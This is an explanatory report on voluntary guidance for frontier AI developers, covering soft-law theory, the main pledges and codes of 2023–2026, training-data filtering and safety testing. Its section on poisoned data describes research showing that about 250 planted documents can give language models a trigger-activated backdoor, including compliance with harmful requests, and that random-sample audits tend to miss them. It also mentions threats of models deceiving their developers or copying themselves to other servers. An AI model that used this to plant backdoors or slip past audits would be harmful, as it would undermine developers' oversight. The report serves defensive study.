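# Voluntary guidance for frontier AI developers on safety testing and transparency

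## What is soft law, and which documents guide frontier developers?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, governments, standards bodies and industry groups have published documents on how these companies should test their models, which outsiders should examine them, and what the public should learn about the results. Some are government advice that nobody signed. Others are public promises by companies, or codes that developers helped negotiate. Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning written expectations about conduct that no court or regulator enforces directly. Hard law means statutes, regulations and treaties, which bind those they cover and carry legal consequences.

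### Terms that recur in the guidance

An AI model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model performs well. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Governments have defined the term slightly differently. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of commitments that the US government obtained from leading companies, covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Three months later, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) applied to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones of the day. A new model exactly as capable as GPT-4 would therefore have met the UK definition but not the US one. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold,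 such as an amount of computing power or a test score, for settling disputed cases.

Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights, so that anyone can run and alter the model. DeepSeek in China and Meta in the United States have released models this way. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer withdraw a faulty model, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

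An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity. Red teaming is adversarial testing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) defines it as testing a system's safety and security with techniques meant to exploit its deficiencies. A red-teamer might try to coax a recipe for a toxin out of a model trained to refuse. When an outside organisation tests the model or audits the company, this is usually called third-party assessment.

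Developers describe this work in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it then does. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders would look there for evidence that the company kept the commitments in its framework. Data curation means choosing, filtering and documenting a model's training data, and it happens before there is a finished model to test.

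### Obligation, precision and delegation

The usual way of grading soft law comes from international relations. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes rules along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses, so that others may judge their behaviour by legal rules and procedures. Precision is how clearly the rule states what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority a third party, such as a court or an agency, has to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps add to it. The paper's model case of hard law is a statute that caps emissions of a pollutant. It binds everyone in the country, its requirements are unambiguous, and courts and agencies apply it.

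Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the paper's five authors, built a definition of soft law on this scheme. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adopts their definition. Hard law consists of precise, binding obligations with a third party to interpret them, and soft law begins where an arrangement is weaker in at least one of those respects. Soft law is therefore a residual category and a matter of degree.

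Not every lawyer accepts this. According to Shaffer and Pollack, legal positivists hold that law is binding by definition, which makes "soft law" close to a contradiction in terms. Shaffer and Pollack grant that a judge has to treat a text as either binding or not. But people still negotiating a text have many more options, so the scale is more useful to them. It is also more useful for AI guidance, because nearly all of that guidance is non-binding and a yes-or-no test would group a one-page list of values with a detailed testing protocol.

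The dimensions can vary independently, which Abbott and colleagues illustrate partly with the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was a binding treaty, but most of its substantive commitments were general exhortations, so it would have been hard to show that any state had broken them. The Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later. By contrast, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise.

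The same spread appears within a single AI document, the White House's non-binding commitments of 2023. One commitment is to mark AI-generated sound and images. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user, and the default voices of AI assistants are exempt. A company can tell whether it has done this. Another commitment, to support the development of AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer detection, is so broad that almost any AI company would probably claim to meet it.

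Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could still ask whether more law-like rules have more effect. A low score on all three dimensions therefore doesn't show that people ignore a text, and companies have kept their AI pledges unevenly. The scheme is also limited here because it was made for states, while the parties to AI guidance are mostly companies, which are already subject to domestic courts.

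### Four kinds of document

Guidance written for developers carries the least obligation, since the companies have not agreed to anything. The UK government was unusually frank about this in *Emerging processes*. It called the document a "potential menu", said it should not be read as policy that companies must enact, and left companies to judge which items applied to them. Such guidance varies a good deal in precision. *Emerging processes* recommends that companies base the thresholds in their safety frameworks on observations specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. This demanding standard is about as good a working definition of precision as the field has, but the government did not apply it to its own list.

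A signed pledge adds a promise to plain guidance. Its obligation is still low in Abbott and colleagues' scheme, which counts only legal obligation and treats it as different in kind from other obligations. A company that breaks its pledge may damage its reputation. Unlike plain guidance, a pledge lets critics point to a named company and a sentence it agreed to.

Codes that a public body negotiates with developers tend to be longer and more precise, since companies that expect to follow a code have reason to argue over its wording. The main example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also involves more delegation than the other documents, because the European Commission's AI Office receives and reads what signatories submit.

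Technical standards are the fourth kind. Abbott and colleagues class them as low in obligation, high in precision and low in delegation. They note that people often have an incentive to follow a coordination standard if they expect others to follow it. The best-known example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard of December 2023 for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Private auditors can certify a company against it, which gives it somewhat more delegation than that classification suggests. It is precise about management procedures but contains no capability threshold for frontier models.

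Nearly all of these documents are weakest on delegation, and this weakness matters more when the wording is loose. Abbott and colleagues observe that legislators facing uncertainty often combine vague rules with a strong interpreter, as in the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute. Frontier AI guidance also has vague rules and deals with uncertainty, but it mostly lacks such an interpreter. Under the White House commitments, companies were to give "significant attention" to biological and cyber risks when they designed their red teaming, but the text names no one to decide how much attention is significant, so in practice the company decides. Similarly, Shaffer and Pollack point out that when an agreement between states has no third party to supply a common reading, each side can more easily find words to justify what it did.

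### The main documents, 2023 to 2025

The first text in the series, the AI Risk Management Framework, is older than most of the pledges and wider in scope. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, published it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, deploys or uses AI. In July 2024, NIST added a companion volume on generative AI, and its AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) issued draft guidance specifically for developers of powerful models on how to keep others from misusing them. The institute revised the draft in January 2025. All of these documents are guidance in the strict sense, meaning that nobody signs them.

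The White House commitments followed on 21 July 2023. The first seven companies, which ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) names, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The form is a pledge of eight points. The companies undertook to:

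- red-team their models, with help from independent experts
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased weights from theft
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do
- give priority to research on risks to society
- build AI that helps with major social problems

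The government presented the list as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended it to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, six US companies signed another set of voluntary commitments, the White House accord, on 29 September 2026, and the administration has since attached deadlines to some of them.

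The UK government published *Emerging processes* on 27 October 2023, days before it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It had encouraged frontier companies to publish their own safety policies ahead of the summit, and it meant the document partly as a guide for people reading those policies. The addressees were, in its own words, a "very small number" of organisations. It lists nine processes:

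1. Responsible capability scaling: assess risks before building or releasing a model, fix thresholds in advance together with the safeguards each one triggers, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are not ready.
2. Model evaluations and red teaming, including evaluation by independent outsiders.
3. Model reporting and information sharing, with different details going to governments, other developers, independent third parties and the public.
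4. Security controls, including protection of the weights.
5. A reporting structure through which outsiders can notify the company of vulnerabilities.
6. Identifiers of AI-generated material, such as watermarks.
7. Priority for research on the risks of AI.
8. Prevention and monitoring of misuse once a model is in use.
9. Data input controls and audits: examine the training data and remove material likely to give the model dangerous capabilities.

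The second through seventh correspond to promises companies had made in Washington that July. The UK government added the eighth and ninth because it thought risk management would probably need more than those promises. The first became the most influential of the nine because it essentially describes a safety framework, the kind of document companies promised to publish the following spring.

On 30 October 2023 the Group of Seven, the forum of large advanced economies, released its International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems. It is usually called the Hiroshima code because it grew out of talks that began under Japan's presidency. Its eleven actions range from testing before release to measures on training data. The title is a little misleading because governments wrote the code for developers, which makes it closer in form to the British guidance than to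 a code whose signatories negotiated the text.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from 21 May 2024, when the UK and South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies initially signed, including Zhipu AI from China, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and most of the large American developers. The pledge is more precise than the 2023 pledge in that each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by a set date, the next summit in France in February 2025. Readers could then check whether a company had published its framework, though this didn't show whether the framework was any good.

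In December 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close ties to the government, published safety commitments that seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. The commitments cover safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure, transparency and research. Their outline resembles that of the Seoul pledge more than one might expect, given how different the political systems behind them are.

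The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is the longest of these documents. Independent experts drafted it through several rounds of comment from developers, academics and civil society groups. Any provider of general-purpose models in the European market may sign. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the code is tied to duties in the EU's AI Act, so it is close to hard law.

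### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest document in the series, the Dumfries House Principles on AI, is from 4 December 2026. In September, King Charles III invited AI leaders, among them Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. According to Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), they met to consider whether they could champion a common set of principles. The foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text with participants in confidential talks. At the launch reception at Buckingham Palace, the King acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the process.

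*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, lists the headings of the ten principles in order. The first two are that AI is an essential engine of human progress and that prudence at the frontier is common sense. The third is that AI must serve people and the environment, the fourth that power over AI carries responsibility and should not escape accountability, and the fifth that human accountability must hold where the stakes are ultimate. The sixth extends the principles to the physical world as well as the digital one. The seventh is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. The last three concern a fair sharing of benefits and burdens, fulfilling work, and education for the young and the disadvantaged.

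This is very soft on all three dimensions. The Ditchley Foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system and offers the principles as values and limits against which people can judge their choices. None of the ten headings contains a test, a threshold or a date. The grammatical subject is usually AI itself, power or accountability, so it is unclear who would be at fault if AI were not honest by design. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the text and in the same statement listed some of what applying it would require, starting with clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

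Sources differ on whether companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories and says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, says only that people from those companies and others worked on the text. This is closer to the foundation's announcement, which names participants but lists no signatories. The announcement quotes George Osborne of OpenAI welcoming the principles, which commits the company to less than signing them would.

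Press accounts also made the wording stricter. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) describes humans as always in control of the technology, while the heading in The New Statesman concerns accountability, and only where the stakes are ultimate. These readings differ in substance, since a company can be accountable for a system it doesn't control. Both will probably remain in use because there is no third party to interpret the principles.

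In The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Hassabis treats the principles' generality as a merit, praising the initiative for looking beyond regulation to questions about the values people want to live by. That is a fair defence of a statement of values, but the principles add nothing on safety testing to what the same companies had already promised in 2023 and 2024.

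### Which documents cover what

Five subjects matter most for a frontier developer: training data, safety testing, outside checks, publication, and the release of weights. Every document except the Dumfries House Principles covers testing. Most of the texts that governments wrote themselves cover training data, but the two big international pledges, made in Washington and Seoul, do not. Open release is covered least. Several documents mention weights only as something to protect from theft, which is of little help to a developer that plans to release them.

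| Document | Training data | Safety testing | Outside checks | Publication | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidance (2023–2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the draft on misuse |
| White House commitments (July 2023) | No | Yes | Yes, outside experts and rewards for finding flaws | Yes, a report for each major release | Only protection of unreleased weights |
| UK government, *Emerging processes* (October 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Briefly, as one way to deploy a model |
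| G7 Hiroshima code (October 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only protection of weights |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | No | Yes | In part, "as appropriate" | Yes, a safety framework | Only protection of unreleased weights |
| Chinese industry commitments (December 2024) | Data security | Yes | No separate commitment | Yes, in general terms | No separate commitment |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Yes, documentation and copyright | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes, for the most capable models | In part; much goes only to regulators | In part, through exemptions |
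| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | No heading | No heading | No heading | "Transparent by design" | No heading |

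## What should guidance ask about training data?

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large collection of text, much of it copied from the public web. They then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples, for instance to teach it to refuse harmful requests.

The UK government set out four practices for all this data in the last of its nine processes. Developers should collect data lawfully and sparingly, audit it before training, act on what the audit finds, and let outsiders examine it. The audit should also cover the datasets customers use to fine-tune a model, since small datasets of this kind have a disproportionate influence on its behaviour. Auditors should look for information about weapons or terrorism, private information, bias, misinformation, and harmful content such as child sexual abuse material.

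The aims in this list need different methods. Text that teaches hazardous technical skills is mostly legal and often useful to scientists, so removing it can make the model less useful to them. Developers must remove illegal material regardless of how it affects the model. Poisoned data is text that an attacker has planted to change how the model behaves, and it may look harmless. Documenting where data came from and who holds rights in it doesn't involve removing anything. A developer can do one of these well and neglect the rest, so a guideline should have a separate question for each.

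### How a filter for hazardous knowledge works

The best-documented filter comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and AISI, wanted to keep a model from learning biology that is itself harmless but closely related to bioweapons. Their pipeline had three steps:

1. **Keyword screen.** A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set.
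2. **Classifier.** A small language model, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, read the remaining documents and gave each a probability of being hazardous.
3. **Removal or replacement.** The team dropped documents above a chosen probability. In one version they filled the gap with documents that the keyword screen had caught but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science in the data about the same.

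The step that needs less computation runs first so that the classifier reads only about a twelfth of the documents. The team estimated that the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The main choice is how strictly to filter. Suppose 1,000 documents in a collection of a million are hazardous. A keyword screen flags 950 of them, along with 80,000 harmless ones. A lenient classifier then removes 90% of the flagged hazardous documents and 5% of the flagged harmless ones, while a strict classifier removes 98% and 20%.

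| What the developer removes | Hazardous documents left in | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the keyword screen catches | 50 | 80,000 |
| What a strict classifier rejects | 69 | 16,000 |
| What a lenient classifier rejects | 145 | 4,000 |

No classifier can get below 50 in this example, because the documents that the keyword screen let through never reach the classifier. Even the lenient setting deletes more than four harmless documents for each hazardous one, because hazardous documents are rare. A loss of 4,000 documents in a million is small overall, but it would fall mostly on virology and neighbouring fields.

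O'Brien and colleagues' figures show the same effect. In the last stage of pretraining, which used more specialised text, the keyword screen alone would have removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier lowered this to 4.96%, so it cleared nearly half of the documents the keywords had caught.

### What filtering does to the model

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), filtering the data for some models but not others. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to bioweapons. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

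They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted the attack after 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, and one in the comparison failed even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text. This durability matters most for open-weight models, whose developers can't add safeguards later.

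The protection failed when the missing knowledge was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer using the abstract of a biology paper. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, restored the protection. But no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model. That is less reassuring when the model can run its own searches and explain what it finds.

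The models were also small, text-only and far weaker than frontier systems, and WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge, not the ability to build anything. O'Brien, the lead author, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety, and he worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution.

Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's own experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models with and without the flagged documents. With the filter they chose, accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its lead over guessing. Performance on general knowledge, science, code and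 prose did not drop significantly.

A developer that reports only its classifier's accuracy has not shown that its filter works. Chen and colleagues found that a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best detector on test documents written by a language model. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

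In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, their filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about a thirtieth of the computation. Both methods worked better as models grew, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion parameters is still tiny by frontier standards.

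Developers of biological models already rely on filtering their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and fungi, among others), and that the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. The study measures durability as the amount of computing needed to recover the lost ability through fine-tuning. Guidance could use the same measure, since it gives a rough idea of which attackers a filter would stop.

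### What to ask about filtering, and how to check it

O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what frontier developers had published about their own data filtering by mid-2025. None gave precise details of what they had filtered, how, how much, or how they had judged success. Guidance could reasonably ask for these four details. Disclosure has not obviously improved since. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, personal data and sexual content among the material removed, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. Its account of the filtering includes no quantities or test results.

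An outside checker could label random samples of the documents the filter kept and those it removed, to estimate how often it keeps dangerous documents and removes harmless ones. The UK government suggests drawing on biosecurity experts, because a layperson may not recognise a dangerous passage. The checker should also test the finished model with no help, with the relevant text in the prompt, and after fine-tuning. Filtering looks best in the first condition, so a developer that reports only that result would overstate how well filtering works.

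Guidance should not rely on filtering to improve a model's general behaviour as well. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text has sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to refuse it. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but not for general tendencies. The UK government had already suggested that developers use some labelled harmful text to train models to refuse harmful requests.

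### Illegal material

Removing illegal material involves no trade-off between safety and usefulness, so a guideline can simply recommend it. The guideline should also recommend that developers state which country's law they applied, since laws on terrorist content, for example, differ between countries.

An auditor can't freely browse a collection that may contain child sexual abuse images, because possessing them is a crime in many countries. A practical check is for the developer to match its files against the lists of digital fingerprints that child-protection organisations keep, and report how many matches it found and deleted. This catches only known images. To find new material, the developer has to rely on classifiers, which make the same two kinds of error described earlier.

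### Poisoned data

Attackers can alter public web pages that developers later collect for training. They could use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning a large model took about as many planted documents as poisoning a small one. They trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. Each planted document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although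 the largest had seen over twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, but Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Again, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Nobody has shown publicly that 250 documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in a frontier model, which is far larger than the models tested and goes through much more training afterwards.

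Even so, the result undermines audits that check a random sample of the training data. If the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set would hold roughly 155 million documents. A random sample of 100,000 would then have about an 85% chance of containing no poisoned documents. Ordinary tests of the finished model can also miss a backdoor, because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

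Guidance should ask how developers collect, protect and clean training data. A developer can keep dated, fingerprinted copies of each source so it can later tell whether someone changed a page shortly before collection. It can also restrict and log who edits fine-tuning data, which often comes from outside contractors. A checker could add harmless marked documents to a copy of the raw data and count how many remain after cleaning. The UK government's audit list recommends assessing the provenance and integrity of data but leaves out deliberate poisoning.

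### Origin and rights

The most detailed form for documenting training data comes from binding law. The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market, including providers of open-source models, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form. Voluntary guidance elsewhere could use the same form.

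| Subject | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|
| Size | One of three bands per type of data; the top band for text is over 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets | Name and link for any that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type |
| Commercially licensed data | Only whether there is any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
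| Scraped websites | The crawlers, their behaviour, the dates, and the top 10% of domains by volume (a shorter list for small firms) |
| User data | Whether the provider used it, and from which services |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it |
| Illegal content | A general description of the measures taken against it |

The EU's training data form serves people with legal claims, such as authors and those whose personal data a company has scraped. A newspaper could learn that its website was a major source but not which articles the provider used, and the EU's AI Office will not check individual works. The form has no dedicated field for hazardous knowledge or data poisoning, so a provider could complete it correctly without revealing anything about either. A safety guideline would have to add fields for both.

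Providers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. The duty to do so applied to new models from August 2025, but *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries and one similar document in January 2026. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best was for Apertus, a Swiss open model. The similar document was Microsoft's, for Phi-4. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had trained on public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

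The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Far more summaries existed by the time enforcement began, but some were hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that Google, Anthropic and Mistral had put theirs on dedicated pages, which the researchers found only after much manual searching. A guideline could save readers that search by asking developers to link to the summary from the model's own page.

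### Secrecy, lawsuits and lost science

In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a member of the *Deep Ignorance* team, says that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic hide the details of pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns. The competitive concern is strongest for the exact mixture of sources, which the EU form doesn't require, and much weaker for a safety filter's error rates, which would hardly help a rival build a better model. For closer inspection, the UK government proposes giving auditors privacy-preserving access, or synthetic datasets with the sensitive parts removed.

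The fear of lawsuits is harder to answer, because one stated purpose of the EU summary is to help rightsholders enforce their claims. A company that voluntarily named its sources would give potential claimants evidence, while competitors that stayed silent would not. Voluntary requests to name sources will probably achieve little unless a law requires every company to answer. But the fear of lawsuits doesn't justify withholding an account of what a company removed for safety, so guidance should request that account separately.

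Some details should stay private for safety. The UK government warns that tools for finding dangerous information can help people who want to misuse it, and O'Brien and colleagues did not release the text they had filtered out.

The loss of useful science is the most serious objection to filtering itself. A model that knows little virology is also less help to someone developing a vaccine. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company which keeps its weights private could train on filtered data and let trusted users' models consult a restricted database. Two methods from 2026 keep the knowledge in the model and control access to it instead:

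- In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), researchers train a model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker that the company's servers insert, and to refuse otherwise. This would do little for open weights, since anyone running the model could insert the marker.
- Anthropic has tested GRAM, which confines dual-use knowledge to modules that a developer can switch off. The company has not used it in any Claude model or tried it at frontier scale, and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

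Filtering tools can also serve political ends. *Position* argues that methods for removing hazardous text work equally well for suppressing facts or viewpoints, and that keyword filters make it especially easy to remove a historical event. *Position* (2026) adds that anyone who filters or manipulates public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. Guidance can reduce this risk by asking developers to publish the categories they filter, in enough detail for outsiders to notice when a list meant for weapons has expanded to other topics.

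## What should guidance ask about safety testing?

Filtering makes it less likely that a model learns something dangerous, but a developer has to test the trained model to find out whether it did. A full testing programme has seven steps. The developer names a threat, sets a capability threshold, chooses tests, draws out the model's full ability, tests the safeguards, decides what to do, and tests again after changes. The order matters, because a developer that sets its threshold after seeing the results can always set it slightly above them.

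NIST's draft guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, covers most of this sequence. The January 2025 version has seven objectives: anticipate misuse, plan how to manage it, prevent theft of the model, measure the risk, manage it before deployment, respond to misuse after deployment, and be open about the risk. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Its report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is the easiest place to compare the companies' own promises.

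| Element | Frameworks that have it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Tests that draw out full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Safeguards on the deployed model | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

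All twelve companies promised safeguards, but only seven promised to test in a way that doesn't underestimate the model's capabilities. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, which mean little if nobody has tried to get the model's best performance.

### Threats and thresholds

A usable description of a risk names the attacker, the attacker's skills and resources, the harm, and the point at which the model would help. "Biological risk" alone is too vague to test. NIST AI 800-1 calls this kind of description a "threat profile" and recommends that developers keep a list of them. It also recommends that developers use existing models to estimate a new model's capabilities before training it, so that they have time to prepare safeguards.

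Three threats recur in the frameworks that METR compared: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Fewer companies cover models that copy themselves to other servers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their own developers. NIST AI 800-1 is about misuse by people. A company that followed it alone could skip tests of what a model does without being told to, which mattered in the summer of 2026.

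A capability threshold marks the point at which a threat calls for stronger safeguards. The companies measure it against different baselines. For OpenAI, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology when it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If rival models already gave novices the same help, a company using Meta's wording could argue that its own model enabled nothing new, but the help would still count under OpenAI's wording.

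Meta's approach has some merit because it tries to measure how much risk one more release adds. But it lets each company's acceptable level of risk rise as other companies' levels rise. Guidance should recommend a fixed baseline and treat the comparison with rival models as extra information.

Vague wording is a further problem. Anthropic's framework refers to a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and Microsoft's refers to "meaningful uplift". The UK government said in 2023 that observers should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Neither phrase would meet that standard unless the company explained it. A developer could define its phrase by naming a test result in advance. For instance, it might count the threshold as crossed if novices with the model complete a harmless stand-in for a laboratory procedure twice as often as novices with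 a search engine.

The EU code of practice partly does this. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Without that unreached tier, a company's model could exceed the highest threshold, and the company would have no rule for its next model.

### Choosing the tests

In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya. It wrote the document for evaluators outside the companies, but nearly all of the advice also suits developers' own staff. Much of the document builds on NIST AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluation, which is the source of three principles for designing a test: results should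 be comparable between models, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control.

According to NAAIMES, evaluators should first write down why they are testing, which capability they mean to measure, and why the chosen tasks represent it. Testers often skip this step. For example, a multiple-choice biology test measures knowledge, while the thresholds above are about practical help to a person with limited skills. A score on that test, whether high or low, is therefore only weak evidence of whether a model gives such help.

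Developers can combine several kinds of test to narrow this gap. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials to see whether novices did better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested how well the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and used a public biology benchmark. The novice trials resemble the threat most closely, but they are slow and expensive. Developers can run a benchmark on every version of a model and use the results to decide when another trial is due.

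Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once the best models all score near the top, the scores no longer distinguish between them. If the questions have leaked into the training data, a model may answer from memory. Keeping the questions private reduces that risk but makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

The network's document leaves out red teaming, studies with human participants, tests of agents (models that use tools and act over many steps), and tests of how a model tends to behave. These are the tests closest to most companies' thresholds. The network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and a METR protocol for agents, and to the research organisation RAND for studies with human participants. A guideline that cites only the network's document would leave the most important tests largely uncovered. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*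 (2026) lists agents as a priority for the network's next round of advice.

The same AISI post summarises advice from France's institute that testers with little money should work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. Well-funded companies could follow this advice too, because a company is testing for publicity if no result would delay a launch.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

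A model's first attempt at a task can be much worse than its best. The model may misread the instructions, refuse to answer, or lack a tool it needs. Elicitation means adjusting the prompts, tools and settings until the test shows what the model can do. An attacker with enough time would make similar adjustments, so a developer that doesn't will underestimate the risk.

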